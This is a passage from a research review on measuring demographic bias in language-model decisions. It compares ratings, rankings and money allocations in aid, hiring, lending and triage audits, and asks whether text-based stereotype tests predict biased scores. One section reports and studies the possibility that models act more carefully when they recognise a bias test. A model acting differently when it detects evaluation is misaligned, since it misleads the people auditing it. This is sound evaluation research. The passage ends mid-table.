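Owusu and colleagues also traced which connections inside the models carried the anchoring effect. Each model processed low and high numbers through nearly the same parts, but those parts were mostly in the earlier layers of Llama and the middle to later layers of Qwen. Preventing anchoring by editing a model's internal states might therefore require a separate solution for each model.

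Huang and colleagues tested several simpler remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of questions that still produced anchoring.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Tell the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Provide background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Let the model revise its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tune on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
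| Have the model set a standard before answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

With about 100 questions, a change of two or three percentage points is only two or three questions. Most of the larger changes were for the worse. Adding background knowledge made Llama much easier to anchor, perhaps because it added material that could influence the answer. Having the model first set a standard for its answer helped Llama but not Qwen.

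Jhang tried asking the model for five estimates, each with a weight, and averaging them. The idea comes from research showing that the average of a person's repeated guesses can be more accurate than a single guess. But people in that research guess at different times, while the model writes all five estimates in one reply, where each can influence the next.

This method did not reliably reduce the effect of random numbers. Qwen's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 and GPT-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20, but both changes were well within the margin of error. The influence of the supposedly reliable source increased in all six tests. The increase was clear for GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen and the high-reasoning version of Gemini, although Jhang did not correct these comparisons for the number of tests.

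Telling a model to ignore an irrelevant number may not stop the number from influencing its answer. Jhang's review of earlier research cites a study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored despite such instructions and step-by-step reasoning. It also cites a study of price negotiations that found less anchoring in reasoning models, so the evidence on reasoning is mixed.

Removing an irrelevant number from the prompt would be more reliable than any of these remedies, but someone must first recognize that it is irrelevant. Removing every number would be a mistake because relevant ones can make estimates fairer, as market values did for car and house offers.

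## Rating, ranking and dividing money among the same applicants

Which group a model favors can also depend on the kind of answer requested. GPT-3.5 often preferred White women for hiring but offered them lower salaries than White men. That reversal could come from the subject (hiring or pay) or from the form of the answer (a choice among eight people or an amount for one). Two linked experiments from 2026 separate these explanations better because models gave several kinds of answer about the same cases.

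### Three ways to judge a request for aid

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge 600 appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education. Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand, using about 1.3 million campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe as a guide. Each came in eight versions, with names typical of men and women from four racial groups.

In the first task, a model saw one request and rated its priority from 1 to 5. In the second, it saw two, four or five requests together and ranked them. In the third, it divided $10,000 among the same sets of requests. The table compares each group's ratings and rankings with those of White claimants, with 95% intervals in parentheses. Negative numbers mean a lower priority.

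| Group | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

Lukk concludes that the format of a bias audit can reverse the direction of the bias it finds, which could explain why earlier studies disagree. But only Asian claimants clearly gained in one task and lost in the other, and both effects were tiny. Their loss of 0.067 positions is equivalent to falling one place in one of every 15 rankings. Gender had no clear effect on the ratings.

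The experiment also can't show what caused the reversal, because models always rated requests alone and always ranked them side by side. The cause could be being asked to rank or seeing other claimants.

### Equal shares until the comparison was hidden

Lukk ran two versions of the ranking and money tasks. In a transparent bias audit, the requests visibly differ only in the group cue, so Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim might all tell the same story about a broken car and two months of unpaid rent. In a disguised bias audit, each name comes with a different story, so a single prompt doesn't look like a test of race.

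Different stories would normally make the comparison unfair, because some needs are more urgent than others. Lukk corrected for this by rotating the names and stories across sets of four prompts.

| Prompt | First request | Second request | Third request | Fourth request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
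| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

Across the four prompts, each group gets every story once and every position once. The advantages of a good story or an early position therefore cancel out when the researcher averages each group's results.

In the transparent tests of race, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, giving equal shares in only about a third of cases. In the disguised tests, the median model split the money equally just 2% of the time. The average racial gap rose from $36 in the transparent tests to $121 in the disguised ones, which is about 5% of the average $2,500 share. The gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

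Lukk argues that transparent tests understate the disparities models would produce in more realistic settings. That is plausible, but some of the $121 is probably due to chance. The figure averages the size of each model's gaps and ignores their direction, so random differences don't cancel out. If random variation typically moved each person's share by $500, the average gap with 120 disguised prompts per model would be roughly $50 even without any bias. In the transparent tests, equal splitting left little room for random gaps.

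*FairFund-Bench* has no control prompts in which all four claimants in a disguised test have names from the same group. Any gap between those claimants would have to be noise, so such prompts could measure how much noise there is.

### Why the money was needed

The stated cause of a person's need changed the amounts far more than race did. In one of the rent appeals, the writer has lost work because of a damaged car. The damage came from an accident, engine trouble the writer had ignored or a drunk-driving crash, depending on the version.

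On average, models gave people with an external cause $469 more than people who had made a mildly blameworthy choice. The latter group received $691 more than people with a stigmatized cause such as drunk driving. Saying that the person had started counselling or treatment raised the average amount by $795. Grok 4.20 added $3,508, while the other 13 models added about $590 on average.

The versions Lukk calls "causal framings" describe different facts, such as an accident or a drunk-driving crash, so their effects aren't framing effects in the strict sense. Many human donors would also respond to the difference, and whether a charity should is a moral question. Comparing these effects with the effect of race shows their relative size, but it doesn't make a racial gap acceptable.

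The wording of the instructions changed how much the cause of a person's trouble mattered. In disguised tests, the median model gave people whose trouble had an external cause $165 more than people who had caused their own. When the prompt included an instruction to consider who most deserved support, the difference rose to $381.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs when models judge job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, most of them newer than Lukk's: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 12 nameless profiles of each kind from Morla and colleagues and paired each one with all 40 of Lukk's names.

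The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in sets of four. Vohra and Ravikiran, unlike Lukk, told the models they could give equal ranks. They planned 36 comparisons of four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and women) in three fields and three formats. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The ratings still suggest a small advantage for Black applicants, of 0.047 points in hiring (about half of what Lukk found in charitable aid) and 0.045 points in lending. The lending estimate is about three standard errors from zero, so it would have counted as significant had it been the only comparison. Letting two of the models reason before answering reduced the advantage in their hiring ratings from 0.075 points to 0.009, although the second estimate is imprecise. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the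 models accepted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points.

The direct test of a reversal was less informative. Vohra and Ravikiran compared the effect of a Black name on hiring ratings with its effect on hiring rankings. The two effects differed by 0.01 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, which includes a reversal as large as Lukk's. Black claimants were also an odd choice for this test, because they had not been at a disadvantage in Lukk's rankings.

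### How large an effect the results exclude

A finding of no bias is convincing only if the experiment could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately added disparities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 to the triage rankings. Their method clearly detected the two larger disparities but not the two smaller ones, which are about the size of the disputed effects.

The equivalence tests are stronger evidence. Their margins were the effects Lukk had reported, 0.090 points for Black claimants in ratings and 0.067 positions for Asian claimants in rankings. The table shows how large a difference between Black and White applicants the results still allow in each field.

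| Field | Ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Effects above 0.084 points excluded | Effects above 0.052 positions excluded |
| Lending | 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074 points | Only effects of about 0.132 positions or more reliably detectable |
| Triage | 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.021 points | Only effects of about 0.232 positions or more reliably detectable |

The results therefore rule out a rating advantage as large as Lukk's in all three fields, but they rule out a ranking effect of 0.067 positions only in hiring. The first set of hiring rankings was too small to rule it out, and Vohra and Ravikiran collected another set four times as large after seeing the result. They disclosed this and had fixed the margin before collecting the extra data.

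The ranking limit covers only Black applicants, while Lukk's experiment found a loss of 0.067 positions for Asian claimants. The limit therefore doesn't rule out a loss of that size for Asian applicants, even in hiring.

An effect inside the margin could still matter to applicants. A rating advantage of 0.084 points, or about 0.06 standard deviations, would give an impact ratio of about 0.89 if scores were normally distributed and an employer took the top 10%. Lukk's results are a sensible benchmark for testing whether the same effect occurs elsewhere, but they don't show how much bias would be harmless.

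Vohra and Ravikiran also gave their five models Lukk's original aid requests. The estimates had the same signs as Lukk's, with a gain of 0.193 points for Black claimants in ratings and a loss of 0.064 positions for Asian claimants in rankings. Both intervals included zero, so this rerun isn't enough to tell whether the reversal depends on the aid requests or on the older models.

### Why every identical application tied

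Vohra and Ravikiran used four kinds of ranking prompt, including the control missing from *FairFund-Bench*. They then showed each model some of its own prompts in a new session and asked what the request was for. One version was open-ended, and the other offered five answers, including a test of fairness or demographic bias.

| Applications in the prompt | Ties | Called a bias test in an open answer | Called a bias test in multiple choice |
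|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names from different racial groups | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Identical, with different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different, with names from different racial groups | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Different, with names from the same group | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The applicants tied because they had the same qualifications and the prompt allowed equal ranks. A hobby or a name is no reason to prefer one of them, so a tie is the right answer, but it doesn't show how a model would treat applicants whose records differ.

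The hobby test also casts doubt on one of Lukk's arguments. Lukk noted that models split money equally when only race or gender differed, but almost never when the cause of need differed, and inferred that equal splitting was specific to protected traits. But the cause of need is relevant to a funding decision, whereas a hobby usually isn't relevant to hiring, so the models may simply treat people equally when they see no relevant difference. Lukk considers this possibility too, but points out that a model following that principle should also show no racial gap in disguised tests.

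Another possibility is that models behave more carefully when they recognize a bias test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models to choose pronouns for people described by traits such as long hair. Prompts that mentioned gender or resembled test questions made the models more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he". This shows that models respond to features common in bias tests, but not that they recognize the tests.

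The ranking experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the identical applications were also the ones that models recognized as tests. The models also described the hobby comparisons as bias tests, although these did not vary race or gender. They gave these answers after ranking the applications, so the answers don't show what influenced the ranking.

The multiple-choice answers are particularly unreliable. Models identified 74% of the control prompts as bias tests, even though all the names came from the same group. Offering "a test of fairness" as an answer seems to have given them the idea. The open answers indicate that the disguised tests did hide their purpose.

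### Position, and an apparent bias that wasn't

The order of the applications mattered about as much as any group trait. Across the disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data are too imprecise to show that order mattered more than demographics.

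Position can matter much more when a model has to pick a winner, as with the pairs of résumés described earlier. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models chose one summary from each pair, then chose again with the two summaries swapped. The swap changed the choice in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

A random order would spread this advantage evenly across groups but would still be unfair to individuals. An alphabetical order could also favor some ethnic groups, because surnames differ between them. Running each comparison in several orders and averaging the results addresses both problems.

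Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the way they had assigned names to applications made a change in wording appear to cause a large racial bias. One rewording of the rating instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. However, the applications with Black names in this test had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points. Swapping names isolates the effect of race only if every group gets equally strong applications.

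### When the model has to choose

Vohra and Ravikiran left out rankings without ties because they expected position to be the only systematic influence on the order of identical applications. In Lukk's tests, some models gave ties even though ties were invalid. This happened in 6.8% of sets in the transparent tests of race, compared with 0.06% in the disguised tests. Counting these ties as equal treatment reduced the estimated loss for Asian claimants only slightly, from 0.067 to 0.065 positions.

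Some evidence supports the concern about forced choices. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open models pairs of résumés, only one of which had a paragraph about community activities and interests. In most versions, the paragraph hinted at an ethnic background. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs. When it didn't, the models mostly chose the first résumé, and they tended to prefer résumés with the extra paragraph.

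The forced choices also produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 in comparisons with Anglo candidates, far below the usual warning level of 0.80. The disparity disappeared when the prompt allowed ties, and the models' suitability scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious. The ratio may be poor evidence of how a model values candidates, but an employer who forced the same choices could still get unequal results.

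Gender, as well as position, can systematically influence a model's choices. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, presented every pair of options in both orders. In scenarios where being chosen was an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B favoured women over men by 77 percentage points, although it showed almost no gender gap when it judged them separately. GPT-OSS-120B favoured women by only 10 points. When the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer, comparing people no longer produced larger gaps than judging them separately.

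In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with résumés in random order. When nine models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, several favored women and Black candidates in some occupations, while GPT-5 showed almost no preference. Vohra and Ravikiran's results therefore can't rule out demographic effects in forced rankings.

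Letting models decline to choose works well only if they can recognize equally qualified candidates. Castleman and colleagues reworded one résumé in each pair while keeping the qualifications the same, so the models couldn't just notice identical text. For software engineering jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to choose in 95% of these pairs, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 18%.

Llama 3.3 70B did even better than Claude on this measure, at 96%. But when one candidate had an extra qualification, Llama picked that candidate only 44% to 50% of the time, compared with 87% to 93% for Claude. Nearly all of Llama's mistakes were refusals to choose.

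### Other cues and longer workflows

Lukk's experiment and Vohra and Ravikiran's both indicated race and gender only through names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the size and direction of a gap between groups can change with the cue. Castleman and colleagues found that models were generally worse at treating candidates as equal when awards or memberships stated their race or gender than when only names suggested it. With these explicit cues, models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of equal pairs, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

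Small effects in other models also remain possible. Morla and colleagues tested four models on an overlapping set of profiles and found significant differences between groups in four of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt. All four were in hiring, and in all four, names typical of White men had the lowest average scores, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. Their statistical test shows that the groups differed, but not which group was treated differently.

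Companies may also use models as agents that submit decisions through other software. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear racial gap when models entered hiring decisions through a software function instead of writing a number, although the interval for the gap ran from −1.2 to 4.2 percentage points. Morla and colleagues tried prompts that asked a model to reason step by step, to imagine a debate between an advocate and a skeptic, or to say whether it needed more information. The gaps did not grow steadily as the prompts became more elaborate.

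Each of those tests still ended after a single reply, even when that reply contained a request for information. In a longer hiring process, one model might search for an applicant online, a second might summarize the results and a third might score the summary. A name could affect what the first model searches for or what the second leaves out, and a test that changes only the name in the final prompt would not detect either effect.

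## Whether tests of stereotypes in text predict biased scores

Decision audits take a lot of work, because their results can change with the cue, the answer format and the other cases in the prompt. Text audits are easier to reuse, since researchers have published many sets of stereotype questions. They would be a shortcut if models that showed stronger stereotypes in text also gave more biased scores.

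### Elite surnames in Chile

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) used Chilean surnames to test whether stereotypes in text predict biased scores. Some surnames in Santiago are concentrated in wealthy neighborhoods, so a surname can hint at social class. The experiment used ten of these elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames were a control in case models reacted to how unusual a name was rather than to its status.

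In the association test, eight models received a surname and divided 100 probability points among possible backgrounds, such as universities of different prestige. In the decision test, they scored 192 invented applicants for academic programs, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence and appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and without a name. The table compares elite with common surnames.

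| Model | Extra points for a high-status background | Effect on applicants' scores (standard deviations) | Equivalence test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | +0.095 | No |
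| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.0 (unclear) | −0.034 | No |

Seven of the eight models clearly linked elite surnames with high status more than they did common surnames, and all eight clearly linked them more than rare surnames. But any effect of an elite surname on scores was small in five models, which passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 standard deviations. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to pass. Llama's estimate was just inside the margin, but the data didn't rule out an effect outside it.

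Gemini had the strongest association but gave almost exactly equal scores across groups. It still distinguished between applicants, ranking them nearly as the scoring rubric did (rank correlation 0.996). Claude's results were similar. On this task, inferring biased scoring from the association test would have been wrong for both models.

The association test also gave different results when models could reply that a surname did not provide enough information. Gemini still assigned a status to every elite surname and to none of the others. The two GPT models, DeepSeek and Qwen declined every time, although GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen had shown strong associations when forced to answer. A text audit that allowed models to decline would have missed those associations.

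The experiment distinguishes what a model associates with a name from how it scores the person. Both tests asked for numbers, so it doesn't separate prose from numbers. The main decision prompts also stated how much weight to give each kind of evidence, so a surname could have little effect on the score. Removing the weights, or moving the name into a file's metadata, produced no significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Abdullah X had also planned repeat runs and a test in English, but cancelled them because the project had cost $7.10, more than the preset $6.75 limit for running them.

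### Why a weak correlation can mislead

Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated with the effect on scores at 0.20. Across 80 combinations of a model and a pair of surnames, one elite and one common, the correlation was 0.07. These figures are weaker evidence against the shortcut than the results for individual models are.

With only eight models, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the relationship could be strong in either direction. The correlation also depends on the units. Abdullah X used raw score differences, but DeepSeek and Llama apparently scored applicants on a much narrower scale than the other models. With the standardized effects in the table, the correlation is −0.19. The 80 combinations give a narrower interval, roughly −0.16 to 0.28, but this assumes they are independent, which is doubtful because each model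 supplied ten of them.

Another problem is that most of the effects on scores were close to zero, so there was little variation to predict. If eight people all weigh about the same, their heights can't predict much about their weights, even though taller people generally weigh more.

Noise makes this worse. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its results that reflects real differences and not chance. In a standard approximation, noise weakens a correlation as follows:

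observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.80 and the association test has a reliability of 0.90, but the differences between models' effects on scores are mostly chance, with a reliability of 0.10. The observed correlation would then be only 0.24 (0.80 × √0.09). The Chilean result is compatible with both this situation and no relationship at all. In either case, the association test would be little help to a company choosing among these models for this task, because most of them showed almost no bias.

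Researchers can get around the lack of variation by creating it. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues did this with word embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers. Words used in similar ways get similar lists, so researchers can measure whether words for men are closer to words about careers than words for women are.

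Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues strengthened or weakened stereotyped associations in word embeddings. They then used the embeddings in hundreds of English and Spanish models that either identified whom a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech, and measured how performance differed between groups. The strength of the associations and the size of the performance gaps had a moderately high correlation in a few conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most. These models were far simpler than today's, but because the researchers deliberately varied the associations, the result is harder to attribute to a lack of variation.

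In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found that many bias measures for BERT and similar early language models were incompatible with each other, and that the results depended heavily on the choice of words and template sentences. They recommended testing each model on the tasks it would actually perform.

*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* compared Google's VaultGemma with two other small Gemma models, both trained normally, on text and on tables. VaultGemma was trained with a method that limits how much any single training example can influence the model, which seems to have weakened its stereotypes.

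In one text test, models scored pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which contained a stereotype. VaultGemma scored the stereotyped sentence higher 58% of the time, compared with 63% and 64% for the other models. In another test, which required linking pronouns to occupations, VaultGemma chose the stereotyped version 50% of the time, compared with 59% and 62% for the others.

VaultGemma had no consistent advantage on tabular data. The study asked the models to predict incomes from census records, with four or eight worked examples in the prompt that were balanced by race and outcome. The table shows each model's equal-opportunity gap between White and Black people.

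| Model | Gap with four examples | Accuracy with four examples | Gap with eight examples | Accuracy with eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 0.04 | 54% | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.07 | 66% | 0.09 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.11 | 65% | 0.02 | 58% |

VaultGemma had the smallest gap with four examples, but it was barely more accurate than guessing. On the COMPAS records, the models gave everyone the same answer. The study therefore shows that weaker stereotypes in text don't guarantee smaller gaps in tables, but it can't show whether they would reduce the gap in a model that could do the task.

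### Fair on a knowledge test, unequal in salary advice

The Chilean experiment found strong associations but nearly equal scores. By contrast, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) found almost no sign of bias on a knowledge test but frequent differences in salary advice.

In the knowledge test, four models were told to answer multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects as a man, a woman, or a person of a particular ethnicity or migrant status. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between personas showed a significant difference in accuracy, and 2 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

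For the salary test, the user described themselves in the same way and asked what starting salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. The prompt allowed only a dollar amount in reply. This time, 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%) were significant, far more than the 20 or so expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The models often named lower salaries for women than for men, in line with other salary experiments. They also tended to name higher salaries for expatriates and lower ones for refugees.

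The contrast is less striking than it looks, because the two percentages count statistically significant differences, whatever their size. With 30 replies per persona, even a small salary gap can be significant if a model nearly always repeats the same figure. In addition, the knowledge test measured how well a model answered while playing a woman, which is weak evidence of how it would judge or advise one.

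In a third experiment, the model's task was closer to judging people. The user stated their sex, answered a question and asked whether the answer was correct. Wherever the difference between men and women was significant, the model accepted women's answers more often, including wrong ones. Anyone using this test to predict bias in salary advice would have expected the advice to favor women.

### Ten bias audits of the same ten models

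Text audits would be hard to use as predictors if they disagreed about which models are most biased. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten tests of workplace gender bias and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2.

Two well-known tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, found almost no bias because the models nearly always gave neutral answers. The other eight detected bias. The table shows their average results on a common scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers indicate favoring men or following stereotypes and negative numbers indicate favoring women.

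| Test | What the model does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes an imagined person | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Gives opinions about work on a scale | +0.19 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about named people | 0.00 |
| BOLD | Continues a passage of text | −0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes letters of recommendation | −0.04 |
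| Hiring | Chooses one of two equal candidates | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

An average near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions cancelling out, as happened with the reference letters.

In the clearest contrast, models followed gender stereotypes when they described people freely but favored women when forced to choose whom to hire. When the cue was social class, the same models described people in mildly stereotyped ways but chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, a count that includes repeats of the same questions. For age, however, the forced hiring choices matched the stereotype and favored younger candidates.

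Guey and colleagues then checked whether the tests ranked the models in the same order. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages about 0.12 when eight rankings are random. For the eight tests in the table, W was 0.07. The comparison covered nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make any hiring choices. With so few models, only a W above 0.23 would have been significant, so the tests might still agree weakly.

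The disagreement could mislead a company that uses WinoBias to choose a hiring model. Such a company would prefer Qwen3-235B, which scored only 0.18 on WinoBias, to Mistral Large, which scored 0.83, the most stereotyped result of the ten models. But in hiring choices, Mistral Large favored neither men nor women, while Qwen3-235B had the strongest preference for women, at −0.83.

### Different kinds of bias, or too few questions?

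The tests' results might disagree because the tests measure different things, or because each test is too noisy to rank models. Each had only 12 to 40 questions. WinoBias and the hiring test had reliabilities of 0.57 and 0.56, but no other test exceeded 0.39, and BiasLab's was only 0.11. Even if BiasLab and Marked Personas measured the same thing, their reliabilities of 0.11 and 0.39 would limit their correlation to about 0.21.

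Similar models are also harder to rank than very different ones. As a control, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B. If the tests disagreed only because the original ten models were too similar, adding these weaker models should have made the rankings agree more.

Some tests became more reliable, with Marked Personas rising from 0.39 to 0.71, BiasLab from 0.11 to 0.22 and OpinionQA from 0.04 to 0.13. But agreement between rankings stayed at chance, with a W of 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different kinds of bias.

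The control supports that conclusion but doesn't settle the question. BiasLab and OpinionQA were still very noisy with the weaker models included. The researchers also didn't run the two most reliable tests, WinoBias and the hiring test, on those models.

WinoBias and the hiring test may agree more than the overall result suggests. Guey and colleagues' main analysis ranked models by the size of their bias and ignored its direction. On that measure, the published WinoBias and hiring scores have a correlation of −0.59 across nine models. With direction included, the correlation is +0.54, so models with more male-stereotyped pronoun choices tended to favor women less in hiring. That correlation is about as high as we could expect from two tests with these reliabilities.

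Nine models are too few to establish such a relationship, and the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.19 to 0.89. When the researchers included direction for all eight tests, W rose to 0.21, which was still not statistically significant. They attribute the increase to a shared tilt toward one gender, not to agreement about which model is most biased. But a company that wants to know whom a model will favor needs to know the direction of its bias as well as the size.

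The tests would be more reliable with more questions. Guey and colleagues estimate that reaching a reliability of 0.80 on models this similar would take about 38 questions for the hiring test, 248 for Marked Personas and 1,000 for BiasLab. Their study doesn't show how well any of these tests predicts scores or dollar amounts, because none of the ten required a model to score an applicant or name a sum.

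### When word associations did track decisions

The best evidence for the shortcut comes from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 did well on three standard bias tests. On ambiguous questions from BBQ, for example, it correctly answered 98% of the time that it didn't have enough information. But Bai and colleagues found strong stereotypes when they asked less directly.

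Their word test is based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. The word test gives a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asks which name goes with each word in a list. The score is the share of Julia's words that are about home plus the share of Ben's words that are about work, minus 1. If the model gives Julia six home words and one work word, and Ben the reverse, the score is 0.71 (6/7 + 6/7 − 1). A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a complete split along stereotyped lines.

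Across eight models, associations were biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black".

In the decision test, a model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned them roles, such as leading a workshop on weddings or one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign the weddings workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben. Bai and colleagues compared individual replies and found that the odds of a stereotyped assignment were about 2.7 times as high when the association score was one point higher. If GPT-4 made such assignments half the time at a score of 0, it would make them about 73% of the time at a score of 1.

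This is evidence that an association can go along with a decision, but it doesn't show that a separate text audit would predict one. GPT-4 completed both tests in a single prompt, so its own list pairing Julia with "wedding" was already in the conversation when it assigned the workshops and could have influenced the choice. The researchers combined the tests to match each association with a decision, but this design makes a correlation more likely.

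The decisions also closely matched the words in the association test. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the test less realistic, but suggest that bias tests predict decisions better when their content is closer to the decision. That seems plausible, and would be a reason to test the decision itself whenever possible.

Bai and colleagues compared replies from one model, while the Chilean experiment compared different models, as a buyer needs to. Across the eight models Bai and colleagues tested, larger models tended to have stronger word associations, but decision bias seemed unrelated to size.

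The two experiments also gave the models different amounts of relevant information. A typical workshop prompt gave no reason to prefer Julia or Ben, so a stereotype could determine the choice. The Chilean profiles contained evidence about each applicant and instructions for weighing it. A model might therefore have the same stereotype in both situations but apply it only when it has little other information. Testing this would require giving the same model the same decision with more and less evidence.

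GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time and answered yes or no, but some bias remained. It approved 85% of unfavorable assignments for members of marginalized groups and 59% for other people. For favorable assignments, it approved 97% for members of marginalized groups and 93% for other people. None of these tests required a numerical score.

In the blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica (2024) discusses an earlier version of the study and argues that large biases are easy to find because there are so many possible prompts. Jessica suggests considering how likely a task is to occur in real use. By that standard, testing how a model assigns wedding workshops is less informative than testing how it ranks résumés.

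*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason before answering reduces some implicit biases. A text audit run without reasoning could therefore overstate the bias of a model that a company uses with reasoning.

### Fair questionnaire answers and biased letters

Psychologists' questionnaires might also predict biased scores. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. The models rated their agreement with statements such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men."

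Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47, much as people do. This suggested at first that the answers were meaningful. The researchers then compared the scores with the models' behavior in three tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighborhoods to Black and White users, and giving advice on moral dilemmas.

The questionnaires did not predict any of these well. Models with lower sexism scores tended to write more gender-stereotyped letters, and models with lower racism scores tended to recommend neighborhoods less equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity. For moral values, the correlations were negative or only weakly positive.

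Part of the problem is that some models gave unstable answers. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism statements. But noise alone would push the correlations toward zero, and some were strongly negative.

Model size may help explain the negative correlations. Within a model family, larger models tended to get lower racism scores but show larger racial differences in their housing recommendations. Larger models may be better at detecting offensive statements and may contain more information about which neighborhoods are wealthy.

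In the salary experiment, a knowledge test found almost no bias, but bias then appeared in the dollar amounts. Here the letters looked biased even though the numerical answers looked fair, so checking a model's numbers for bias can't replace checking its text either.

### Average scores don't always predict who gets selected

Even auditing the scores themselves for bias can fail to predict who gets a job. Cyberey and colleagues tested ten small or older open models on screening résumés and grading essays. They compared common measures of bias in the models' scores with the gaps in selection between groups when only the top-scoring candidates were chosen.

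| Measure of bias in scores | Correlation with selection gap, résumés | Correlation with selection gap, essays |
|---|---|---|
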